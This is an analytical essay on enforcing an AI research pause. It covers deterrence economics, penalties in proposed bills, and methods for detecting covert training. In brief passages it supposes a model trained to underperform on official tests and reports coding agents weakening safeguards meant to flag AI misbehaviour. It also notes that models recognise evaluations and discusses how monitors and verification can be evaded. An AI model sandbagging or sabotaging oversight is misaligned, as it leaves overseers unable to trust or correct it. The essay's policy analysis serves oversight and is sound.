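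Volkswagen is a strong counterexample to the idea that a large listed company would find secret defection unattractive. It had hundreds of thousands of employees, shareholders and a clear law to follow, yet it cheated for years. It could do so because only a small share of its staff needed to know and the evidence was code inside an ordinary car. A covert training run at a frontier developer would be much harder to hide.

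A closer parallel is a model with a hidden ability. If the law banned models that can automate AI research, a developer could train one to do badly whenever it recognised an official test. An inspector who ran only standard tests would be fooled, as the EPA was. West Virginia's researchers avoided this problem by testing the cars on real roads, and inspectors of AI models would similarly need to examine how a firm uses its models in daily work.

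### Four points of comparison

| Case | Was the rule binding? | Could outsiders measure a violation? | Did a violator need publicity to benefit? | Were individuals punished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | No | Yes, by reading journals | Yes | No |
| H5N1 halt, 2012 | No | Hardly | Mostly | No known violation |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Only for federal grants | Partly, from grant reports | Mostly | No |
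| Gene-edited babies | Yes, but without a specific criminal penalty | Hardly, before the announcement | Yes, for fame | Yes, three people |
| CFC-11 | Yes | Yes, from air samples | No | Rarely |
| Volkswagen | Yes | Yes, with road tests | No | Yes, several people |

Whether the violator needed publicity seems to best explain how long a violation lasted. He Jiankui's experiment became public when he announced it. The foam makers and Volkswagen profited only while nobody knew, and they carried on for years. Scientists took about five years to report the unexpected rise in CFC-11, and Volkswagen's scheme lasted almost ten. An AI start-up that needs customers or investors has to show what it has built, but a large developer could keep a forbidden model for internal use.

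In both of the long-running cases, the violations could be measured, but routine compliance checks missed evidence that outsiders later found. Anyone with the right equipment could have measured Volkswagen's emissions, but officials tested the cars in a way that the company could predict. The outsiders didn't need the violator's permission, because they could rent a car or sample the air. Independent evaluators of AI models mostly can't work without permission, because they depend on the developer for access.

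The voluntary H5N1 halt held and all three of the fully binding rules in the table failed for a time, but this doesn't show that voluntary rules work better. The virologists agreed with the halt and gave up little, whereas governments tend to pass binding laws where people have a strong reason to carry on. The two attempts to keep fission secret are a fairer comparison, because neither was binding and many of the same people took part in both. The second succeeded after the war had convinced physicists of the danger and Breit had got the journals to take part.

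The cases also provide little evidence of how much the threat of prison deters. Liang and Schmidt went to prison after the fraud had ended, and the rules that He broke included no prison penalty. CFC-11 emissions fell sharply with few known prison sentences, apparently because the authorities closed plants and watched the industry more closely. That suggests stopping the activity can matter more than punishing the people, at least where the profit is small, but a frontier developer would have far more to gain than a foam maker.

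### The violations that nobody found

Any list like this leaves out violations that remain secret. If He Jiankui had kept quiet, the three children might have grown up without anyone outside his circle knowing that he had edited their genes. Any scientists who have secretly done something similar would be missing from the list, as would any firms that hid their violations better than Volkswagen did.

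Some violations of the CFC-11 ban may have gone undetected. Eastern China accounted for only about 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. The other 40% or so has no clear source. Some of it could be innocent, because old refrigerators and foam leak the gas for decades. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* explains that uncertainty about those leaks makes illegal production hard to estimate. The monitoring network also has gaps. Scientists could locate the Chinese emissions because two stations happened to be downwind, but they might have missed a similar cluster of factories elsewhere.

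Other carmakers may have cheated as Volkswagen did. The EPA had accused some of using defeat devices since the 1970s, and Honda agreed to pay $267 million in one such case in 1998. In Europe, the ICCT later reviewed a large number of emissions tests on diesel cars and found "extreme" levels of nitrogen oxides in 40% to 75% of tests and vehicle averages. It considered a banned device almost certain at those levels. Carmakers might dispute that inference, since high emissions don't prove what the software does. But if it is even partly right, most of the firms involved never faced penalties close to Volkswagen's.

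The historical record is also biased toward violations, because historians and journalists write about bans that somebody broke, while a laboratory that quietly dropped a forbidden experiment leaves little to write about. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what share of firms or researchers would defy an AI pause. They are more useful for studying how violations stay hidden, but selection bias matters most there, because the methods of concealment on record are the ones that eventually failed.

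## How severe and how certain would punishment have to be?

Volkswagen's fraud eventually cost it more than €30 billion, but a loss that large deters a firm only if its managers think it likely enough to matter. A government that wants firms to obey a pause can raise the penalty, the chance of imposing it, or both.

### The basic condition

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. In his account, a person commits an offence if she expects to gain more from it than from using her time and money in some other way. He argues that criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. The theory describes an impulsive thief rather poorly but a company much better, since companies usually consult lawyers and accountants before doing anything expensive.

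Suppose a violation is worth g to the violator, the chance of punishment is p, and the punishment costs f. On average the violator ends up with g − pf, so it does better by complying when

pf > g, or equivalently f > g/p.

The product pf is the expected penalty, the same quantity as F in the game between two firms.

If a secret training run would give a firm a lead worth $20 billion and the chance of punishment were 30%, the fine would have to exceed about $67 billion ($20 billion ÷ 0.3) to deter it. The $20 billion is illustrative, but it is less than 2% of OpenAI's latest valuation. The EU's maximum fine for OpenAI is about $1.5 billion. At a 30% chance, that is an expected penalty of $450 million, which would deter only a firm with less than that to gain. Even if the EU fine were certain, the firm would still come out $18.5 billion ahead.

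These calculations assume that the firm keeps its lead after the punishment. If officials could take the lead away, the firm would gain g only when it escaped punishment, and the necessary fine would fall to g(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed if the firm keeps its $20 billion lead | Fine needed if it loses the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $22 billion | $2 billion |
| 60% | $33 billion | $13 billion |
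| 30% | $67 billion | $47 billion |
| 10% | $200 billion | $180 billion |
| 1% | $2,000 billion | $1,980 billion |

Taking away the lead therefore helps a lot when punishment is likely, but hardly at all when it is unlikely. Sanders and Casar want their new department to supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, which would remove part of the gain. But the firm's staff would still remember how they built the system, so the fine needed in practice would probably lie between the two columns.

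Becker mainly asked how much crime a society should tolerate, given that police, courts and prisons cost money. Becker finds that if each offence does more harm than good and enforcement is free, penalties should be high enough to stop every offence. People who think restricted research could cause a catastrophe would put it in this category. Someone who thinks most of it would be harmless would accept some violations to save money on enforcement, and would set lower penalties.

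### Certainty and severity

In the formula, a 3% chance of losing $667 billion deters as well as a 30% chance of losing $67 billion. This tempts governments to rely on severe penalties, because a legislature can raise a fine for free but has to pay inspectors every month. Becker suggests this is one reason English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts harshly but caught relatively few offenders. He also quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's rule that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker accepts the rule when the chance of punishment is fixed, but finds that when a government can set both the chance and the severity, a more harmful offence usually justifies raising both.

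Research on crime suggests that certainty matters more than the formula implies. Two early studies that Becker cites, covering seven serious crimes in the United States, found that the chance of conviction usually affected the crime rate more than the length of the sentence did. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin's review of a much larger literature, found consistent evidence that people commit fewer crimes when they are more likely to get caught, but little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters much more crime. For instance, young people in Florida offended only slightly less after they turned 18, even though they then faced much harsher punishment. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, though a modest one for such a severe threat. Among people who risked 25 years to life for their next serious offence, arrests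 were about a fifth lower than in a similar group who did not.

Raising the chance of conviction may deter people more than lengthening sentences partly because people care less about the distant future. Suppose a researcher would give up $3 million, including her lost pay, to avoid each year in prison, and that she discounts the future by 10% a year. A five-year sentence then costs her about $12.5 million in today's terms, and a 20-year sentence about $28 million. Quadrupling the sentence therefore raises the expected cost of breaking the law only slightly more than doubling the chance of conviction would.

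Another explanation, from Becker, is that offenders like risk. Raising the penalty by a given percentage would deter a person who dislikes risk more than raising the chance of conviction by the same percentage, and the reverse would be true for a person who enjoys risk. If he is right, certainty might matter most for founders who have repeatedly bet their companies on the next model, while a long sentence might do more to deter a salaried researcher.

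Most of Nagin's evidence comes from burglary, drunk driving and similar offences. Corporate managers are more likely to know the maximum penalty, so severity could matter more to them. There is less research on corporate crime. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed it in *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016) and found mixed results for single measures such as a new law or a harsher penalty. Combinations of measures deterred more consistently, which fits the record of the CFC-11 ban.

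Making punishment more certain would also be relatively cheap under a pause. In the example, raising the chance of punishment from 30% to 60% would halve the necessary fine, reducing it by $33 billion. Only a few dozen sites might have enough chips for a frontier training run, and inspecting them would cost a tiny fraction of that amount. Small-scale algorithmic research is a harder case, since even a large budget might not make detection likely.

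### Fines that firms can't pay

Nobody can pay a fine larger than everything they own, as the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell point out in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000). This limits f. A start-up with $500 million in assets can lose at most $500 million, however large the statutory fine. At a 30% chance of punishment, no fine can deter it from a violation worth more than $150 million. Polinsky and Shavell see this limit as the main reason to use prison, which can punish people who can't pay any more.

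An established developer has more to lose, but may not hold much of it in cash. A $67 billion fine would be only about 5% of OpenAI's valuation but more than a year of its revenue. The company is losing money, so it would have to borrow or sell shares to pay, while the scandal was lowering its share price.

A rich firm could also put its restricted research in a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary go bankrupt. A 2025 bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would let courts hold a parent company liable if it had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. But the bill would apply only when an AI system had caused significant harm. Breaking a pause may harm nobody for years, so a pause law would need a similar rule that applied to the breach itself.

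### Penalties that come too late

A violator usually profits before it is punished. Volkswagen's scheme ran for almost ten years before the company confessed. If a firm discounts future money by 15% a year, a fine paid five years from now deters only half as much as one paid today, so the fine in the $20 billion example would have to rise from $67 billion to about $134 billion. Setting the fine as a share of turnover at the time of judgment would partly correct for this, because a successful violator's turnover would have grown by then. Managers may discount the future even more than their firms do, since they could sell their shares and leave before the fine is due. An executive who expects AI to transform the economy within three years might not care about a fine that is five years away.

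The government might also decide not to punish a firm that it has caught. The chance of punishment is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that officials then act. If the chance of detection is 60% and the chance that officials act is 90%, the chance of punishment is 54%. If a successful firm becomes so useful that the chance of officials acting drops to 25%, the chance of punishment falls to 15%, and the fine needed to deter the firm rises from $37 billion to $133 billion.

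A developer with a model far ahead of its rivals' might expect to escape punishment, because the armed forces and intelligence agencies would want the model and the developer's failure could hurt the stock market. A president who believed that the country had to win the race to superintelligence could pardon the developer's executives for federal crimes. Officials might also prefer to take over the project. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would require the Energy Department to draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". A firm that expected the state to buy its illegal model, or to hire the people who built it, would hardly be deterred.

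In the worst case, the firm would control a system powerful enough to help it resist the state. No later punishment could deter a developer who was confident of reaching that point. The state would therefore have to act before the project succeeds, by punishing people for starting a prohibited run and by shutting down the computers during the run. According to its sponsors' summary, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers attempts, which would allow prosecutors to step in early. But prosecutors would need to know about the attempt, so early punishment depends even more on detection than late punishment does.

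### Why firms and individuals need separate penalties

A fine on the company falls on its shareholders, who may have known nothing about the violation. The executive who ordered the violation may lose a bonus or her job, but she could become much richer if it succeeds. The company can discipline her, but it can do little more than dismiss her and sue for what she owns. Polinsky and Shavell argued in a 1993 article that the state should sometimes imprison employees for this reason, even when it already fines their employer.

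Prison is a serious threat to AI researchers because they have so much income to lose. Becker counts lost earnings as part of the cost of a prison sentence, so the same sentence costs someone with a high salary more. At the 2025 rate, a year in prison would cost an average OpenAI employee around $1.5 million in stock awards alone.

But a company could compensate people for taking that risk. Take the researcher for whom 20 years in prison would cost about $28 million in today's terms. At a 30% chance of conviction, her expected cost is $8.4 million, so an extra $10 million would persuade her if she weighed only expected gains and losses. Paying 100 such people that much would cost the firm $1 billion, or 5% of its $20 billion gain. Many researchers would refuse any offer, and the offers might lead someone to report the project. Still, if the law punished only individuals, the firm could keep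 the profit while its employees risked prison.

Penalties on a firm can discourage it from monitoring its employees, an effect Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman analyse in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). When a firm is liable for whatever its employees do, monitoring them prevents some violations but also produces evidence of those that still happen, so the firm might save money by not monitoring.

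Suppose that without internal monitoring, there is a 10% chance that a team inside a company secretly does restricted research, and a 20% chance that the state finds out if it does. If the fine is $10 billion, the company's expected fine is 0.1 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $200 million. Suppose monitoring cuts the chance of a violation to 4% but leaves records that raise the state's chance of finding one to 80%. The expected fine becomes 0.04 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $320 million. Monitoring would prevent more than half of violations but raise the company's expected fine by $120 million, on top of what the monitoring itself costs.

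Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to reduce the fine for firms that monitor their staff, report what they find and cooperate with investigators. If such a firm paid a quarter of the normal fine, its expected fine would be $80 million, and monitoring would save it $120 million. The reduction has to be large and dependable, because a company has to decide whether to monitor before it knows what it will find. It should also apply only to violations that the company tried to prevent, so a covert project ordered by the chief executive shouldn't qualify, even if the company kept good records of it.

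### The penalties in the two bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets separate, severe penalties for companies and individuals. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, means forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Individuals would face a 20-year maximum penalty, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti reports that it would apply only "in some cases".

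For a large company, dissolution easily satisfies Becker's condition on paper. If OpenAI's owners stood to lose its entire $1.25 trillion valuation, a 1.6% chance of dissolution would be enough to offset a gain of $20 billion. They would probably lose less, because the company could sell its chips and other assets, but even if they recovered half the value, a 3.2% chance would be enough. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) contrasts dissolution with the highest fines under the EU AI Act, which reach 7% of turnover and which a company can treat as a cost of doing business. For a firm with $50 billion in turnover, 7% would be $3.5 billion.

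Dissolution would matter much less to a start-up with little to lose, whose founders could set up another company the next week. Prison would have to be the main deterrent for them, and for academics and hobbyists, who may have no company to dissolve.

In American criminal law, recklessness, which the Act also punishes, generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Prosecutors often struggle to prove what the head of a large company knew, so this standard would make it easier to convict executives who ignored warnings or arranged not to hear the details. But it could also discourage testing. If tests suggest that a model might be able to automate AI research, the developer knows of the risk and could be reckless to continue, whereas a developer that never ran the tests could say it didn't know. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a clear duty to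 test would be a better solution.

Hawley's bill is milder. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but it would not pause development. Developers could not release a system unless they complied. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a full year would cost $365 million, about 0.7% of OpenAI's annual revenue, and it would take more than 180 years to reach $67 billion. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could presumably impose more. It went to a Senate committee in September 2025 with two cosponsors and has had no floor debate, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A 2026 draft from Senator Blackburn's office reuses its section titles, so the idea may survive in another bill.

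The daily fine has one advantage over dissolution. It grows with each extra day, so a firm that has already broken the rules still has a reason to stop. A legislature could make the fine large enough for a pause by tying it to revenue. For a firm with revenue of $50 billion a year, a daily fine equal to one day's revenue would be about $137 million, and it would reach $67 billion after 16 months. A firm could finish a training run in that time, so even this fine would work only if it came with the power to turn off the machines.

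### Would vague terms stop lawful research?

The Act bans systems with traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the threat of prison makes people cautious about wording like this. Ganglani worries that the precursor rules could cover ordinary engineering. For example, software that automatically tries different training settings is a weak form of self-improvement. A company lawyer who can't tell whether such a tool is legal may advise against using it, because the company gains a little from the tool and could lose everything if it is illegal. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse their bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

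Some caution near the boundary would help a pause by discouraging developers from working just inside the limit. The harm to safety research is more serious. The precursor list includes deceiving humans, and researchers sometimes train small models to deceive in order to learn how to detect deception. On a plain reading, possessing such a model could be illegal. Vagueness could also weaken enforcement, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids.

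A legislature could avoid the problem by punishing only measurable harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, for instance, defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in certain circumstances. This definition is much clearer than "could lead to", but a pause is supposed to prevent such harm, so punishing only after it occurs would defeat the purpose.

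A safe harbour, which protects people from punishment if they meet stated conditions, seems more promising. The law could list permitted activities, such as studying deception in models below a certain size. It could also let a laboratory describe a planned experiment and get a binding answer within, say, 30 days. Once the new department had written its rules, the Act would already require firms to submit plans before development, so officials could use the same process. The protection would have to end if the laboratory had misdescribed its work or if the results went beyond what it had predicted. The NIH attached a similar condition to EcoHealth's coronavirus work.

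Prison could also be limited to the clearest violations. Someone who knowingly trains a model with 10^26 operations when the limit is 10^25 can't plausibly claim the rule was unclear. A dispute about whether a model "greatly accelerates" research could lead to an order to stop and a fine, with prison only for people who knowingly disobeyed the order.

### Would anyone impose the maximum?

Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very high, so raising the punishment can make conviction less likely. Suppose juries would convict 90% of guilty defendants who faced five years in prison but only 20% of those who faced 20 years. The expected sentence would be 4.5 years under the milder law and 4 years under the harsher one. England's old criminal code had a similar problem. It allowed the death penalty for many minor crimes, but the courts seldom carried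 it out.

A jury might feel particularly sorry for a young researcher who had improved an algorithm and hurt nobody. If the defendant were a company, prosecutors would be more likely than jurors to hesitate. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was indicted in 2002 over the shredding of documents related to the energy company Enron. Thousands of employees who had nothing to do with Enron lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. American prosecutors have since often settled with large companies to avoid causing another such collapse. Dissolving a leading AI developer would affect many more people, including customers who depend on its models.

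Supporters of harsh penalties can reply that a long maximum sentence gives prosecutors leverage even if no one ever receives it. A defendant who risks 20 years in prison has a strong reason to plead guilty to a lesser charge and testify against her superiors. The Volkswagen sentences show that American courts send corporate employees to prison when the punishment seems proportionate. The argument is weaker for dissolution, which has no milder form. If the government can only close a company or leave it unpunished, executives may reasonably expect it to leave the company unpunished.

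### A firm with nothing further to lose

If a small violation already carries the maximum punishment, the violator has no reason to avoid a larger violation. The economist George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, called the remedy marginal deterrence, meaning that punishment should increase with harm.

A firm might discover three months into a training run that its engineers have accidentally crossed the compute threshold. If it expects to be dissolved whatever it does next, it may as well finish the run, destroy the records and copy the weights abroad. It might even hope that the finished model would make it too useful to close. The precursor clause makes this worse. If, as Schlangen argues, the leading developers would be in breach on the first day just for possessing their current models, they would already face the threat of dissolution when they decided whether to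 train the next one.

Graduated penalties would give such a firm a reason to stop. A firm that promptly reported an accidental breach and deleted the model might pay a small fine. One that ran a large prohibited project might lose the model and pay several times what it hoped to gain, and the people who knowingly hid the project might go to prison. The government could reserve dissolution for companies that defied a direct order to stop. A grace period at the start would let firms surrender or lock away models that the pause had made illegal.

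The weakness of a graduated scale is that firms may treat the lower penalties as a cost of doing business. If an "accidental" overrun cost only $10 million, developers would often exceed the limit on purpose and claim it was an accident. Officials could respond by making the penalty rise steeply with each repeat and with the number of operations over the limit, and by always taking away the model. A firm that lost every model it trained above the limit would gain little from faking an accident, even if the fine was small.

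## How could restricted research be detected?

Penalties don't deter a firm that expects nobody to find out. The chance of discovery depends on what the research needs, because officials can only look for the things a project has to use, such as chips, electricity, staff and money. A training run of 10^25 operations uses a lot of all four, which makes it easier to detect than developing a better algorithm, which might take only one person and a few chips.

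### The computing behind a new idea

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some innovations need many chips for only a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a large model across chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

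About half of the innovations discussed earlier needed less hardware than eight H100s. About half would also have been allowed under a cap on total operations set at the amount OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took only about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips that are now long outdated. At the speed assumed earlier, eight H100s could repeat them in about three hours.

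Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He helped write the draft international agreement, and his finding supports its case for restricting research as well as chips. But he counted only experiments in published papers, so he left out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at closed companies. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly, and a determined group might have got the same results with fewer chips.

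Computing requirements are also rising. Excluding innovations that took negligible computing, the number of operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide than eight. Part of this growth may have occurred because researchers had more computing available, rather than because they needed more.

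### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, but some matter far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern features from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform equally well. Most features made less than a twofold difference.

They then trained models of various sizes and compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets and estimated that switching to an early transformer improved efficiency about 350-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that switch and a better rule for balancing model size against training data made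 up 88% of the progress they could explain.

An idea like this may look unimpressive on eight chips. A researcher might need large experiments to recognise its value, and would certainly need a large cluster to exploit it, so the most valuable research may also be the easiest to detect. The result also casts doubt on the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of progress may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, or roughly 35% a year. Nobody would build a dangerous model with so little computing, but a compute threshold might become less effective more slowly than the threefold figure implies.

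These are extrapolations from very small models, with at most 29 million weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests another explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. Under a pause, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small scale instead.

Better methods can reduce the computing needed to train a model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for a Llama model that performed no better, and concludes that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop improvement. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but even if the figures are right, repeating the run would take about 20 years on the 16 chips that the draft agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored.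 A small group could therefore invent a better method but would need someone else's chips to build a frontier model with it. Inspectors would have two chances to find the work, when somebody develops the method and when somebody uses it.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents already do a good deal of AI research. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given without help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

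In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to AI agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them. A covert project would then need fewer people, so there would be fewer who might report it or make a careless mistake.

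Restricted research would still need some good researchers for now. OpenAI's staff complained about AI agents' research judgment and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. However, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in coming up with ideas.

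As agents improve, computing will become the main trace of restricted research, because agents need chips to think as well as to run experiments. Scher thinks this could make detection easier or harder. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, especially if they can run on consumer hardware. But monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, and it can reveal more. Whoever runs the chips can read an agent's instructions, code and outputs, while a human researcher can work out an idea without writing it down.

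A project that rented its AI agents would also leave records of its payments and work with the provider. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, a team of 60 working 250 days a year would spend $36 million. A group with its own chips and a copy of a capable model would leave no such records with anyone else.

### Watching declared organisations

Scher lists 28 ways to check for restricted research, or at least make it less likely. He considers three kinds of violator: secret government projects, established companies, and rogue academics or other small groups. The table compares six of his methods. He doesn't estimate their costs, so the costs in the table are rough judgments.

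| Method | Precedent | Main cost or difficulty | Violators it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | Federal inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 | Needs full-time experts with access to company secrets | Declared organisations |
| Automated code review | Software that scans code for bugs and security flaws | Must be hard to fool | Declared organisations |
| Advance registration of research | Ethics review of experiments on people; approval of clinical trials | Causes delay, and results are hard to predict | Declared organisations, especially careless ones |
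| Review of training on monitored chips | Scher names none | Needs access to training code | Hidden projects that need a large cluster |
| Interviews | Chemical weapons inspectors' right to question staff | Cheap, but people can lie | Hidden projects, including those of governments |
| Search warrants | Short-notice inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which no country has yet used | Intrusive, and officials must know where to look | Hidden projects |

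A resident auditor could attend meetings, question staff and follow up anything odd. METR's review of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and the company could refuse any request, whereas an auditor with legal powers could stay for years and enforce requests. Placing ten auditors at each of 20 companies would cost $100 million a year, at $500,000 per auditor. Finding the money would probably be easier than finding 200 people who could recognise disguised frontier research, since most people with that skill work for the companies. A government could instead require firms to keep records of their code, meetings and computing, and to hand them over on request. Scher thinks firms would accept this more readily, but it would provide weaker evidence.

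Scher ranks automated code review highest among the methods for declared organisations. An AI system would read a firm's code, experiment logs and research documents and flag anything that looked like restricted research. Inspectors could learn, for example, that a program contained a new training algorithm without seeing the program.

Inspectors would have to know that the firm had submitted all its code, that nobody had tricked the reviewing system, and that the system itself wasn't sabotaging the review. Sabotage is a realistic worry because OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

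Even a reviewing system that worked as intended would raise many false alarms. Suppose a company makes 100,000 changes to its code in a month, of which 50 belong to a prohibited project. If the system catches 80% of the prohibited changes and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, it will flag 40 prohibited changes and about 1,000 innocent ones, so about 96% of its alarms will be false. But inspectors need to find only one prohibited change to start an investigation. If they checked a random tenth of the alarms, they would have a better than 98% chance of finding at least one prohibited change. If the project consisted of a single change, they would have only an 8% chance of finding it. So code review should usually detect a sustained project in a firm's ordinary systems, but it would probably miss a single clever change.

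Advance registration is mainly useful for preventing accidents. Researchers would describe a project to the authorities and wait for approval, perhaps through the same process as the safe harbour discussed earlier. If a firm later turned out to be doing restricted research, either the authorities had approved it by mistake or the firm had evaded registration. Evading registration would be a flagrant violation, so the firm would find it hard to claim that it had misunderstood the rules. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, as EcoHealth and the NIH discovered with bat viruses. Approval might also be slow, as it is with ethics committees, though Scher thinks officials could automate much of the process.

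Inspectors could also test a firm's models. If nobody is using more computing or better algorithms, models should stop improving, so a sudden gain would suggest that someone has broken the rules. Scher would treat such a gain only as a reason to investigate. Researchers can't yet predict accurately how capable a model should be, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

### Watching the chips

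Inspectors could learn more by monitoring the computers directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale computing. Three are technical: security features built into chips could record what the chips do, separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

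A firm would declare what it used its chips for. To check the declaration, inspectors would rerun parts of the work on computers they trust. They would then compare the total declared computing with the amount estimated from the sensor readings. A large gap would mean that the chips did work the firm hadn't declared.

This would expose a big training run more easily than a small experiment. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If inspectors can estimate that total to within 5%, they could miss up to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. This is less than the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 for a single run, so they would notice if a firm exceeded the limit within the month. But according to Scher, half of Barnett's innovations needed no more than around 10^21 operations each, so the same margin of error could hide hundreds of experiments. *A system overview for near-term,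 low-trust AI compute verification* also predicts that checking only totals, such as the operations used to train a model, would not be enough.

Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are computing as well as how much. Scher proposes that they review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for new methods relevant to frontier AI. Suppose a group develops a better algorithm on a few hidden chips. To build a powerful model with it, the group would probably need a large cluster, and most large clusters would be monitored. The review wouldn't find the original research, but it would keep the group from benefiting much from it. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the review would be most effective against the most important ideas, because those need large clusters to be useful.

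Monitoring what existing models do is also among the methods Scher values most. Classifiers would scan users' requests and the models' answers for signs of restricted research. AI companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, so adding this check would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the scan covered everything would be much harder. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so the method would provide strong assurance only if it covered nearly all of the relevant clusters. A stricter rule would allow chips to run only approved models, but the closest precedent, copy protection on digital films and software, has a poor record.

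Many of these technologies aren't ready. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to solve every problem they identified, but they expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. If a pause began soon, inspectors would have to rely mostly on people.

### Looking for hidden projects

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects. Agencies could start with the organisations and individuals most likely to be involved, then look for signs such as chip rentals and recruitment. A researcher who thinks the pause is wrong might publish her results openly on principle, and officials could find her by reading new papers, much as international nuclear inspectors read the scientific literature.

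Interviews would be relatively cheap. If an interviewer saw four researchers a day for 200 days a year, 25 interviewers could question a field of 20,000 once a year. They would ask each person whether they had done restricted research since the ban, then compare the answers with their colleagues' answers. A few disciplined people could agree on a false story, so Baker and colleagues are unsure how well this would work. American intelligence agencies use lie detectors, but scientists haven't established that these are reliable for screening. Scher would use a suspicious result only as a reason to ask more questions.

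Under an international agreement, a researcher's own country might supervise her interview to protect her from mistreatment. But if her government runs the covert project, she would have to confess in front of her employer.

A search warrant lets officials examine a suspect's premises, files and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search could find evidence even after an experiment has ended. For a domestic pause, ordinary courts could issue the warrants. For an international one, Scher suggests that a judge the host country has agreed to could issue them, with short notice so local officials can't warn the suspects. Officials would generally need some evidence before they could search, so warrants are better for confirming a suspicion than for discovering a project.

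Police could also pose as recruiters for a covert project or as customers looking for unmonitored chips. Scher ranks such sting operations last among his methods for detecting covert projects. They might still deter more people than they caught, because a researcher who received a real offer couldn't be sure it wasn't a trap. This deterrence could be particularly useful against small projects, which leave few signs for the police to find.

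### Unknown data centres

Scher thinks the hardest problem is a data centre that the authorities don't know about. Its owner could use it to test research ideas and to run AI agents that do the research, and none of the methods for monitored chips would apply. Until AI can do most of the work, a secret project also needs human experts, so officials can look for them as well as for the chips.

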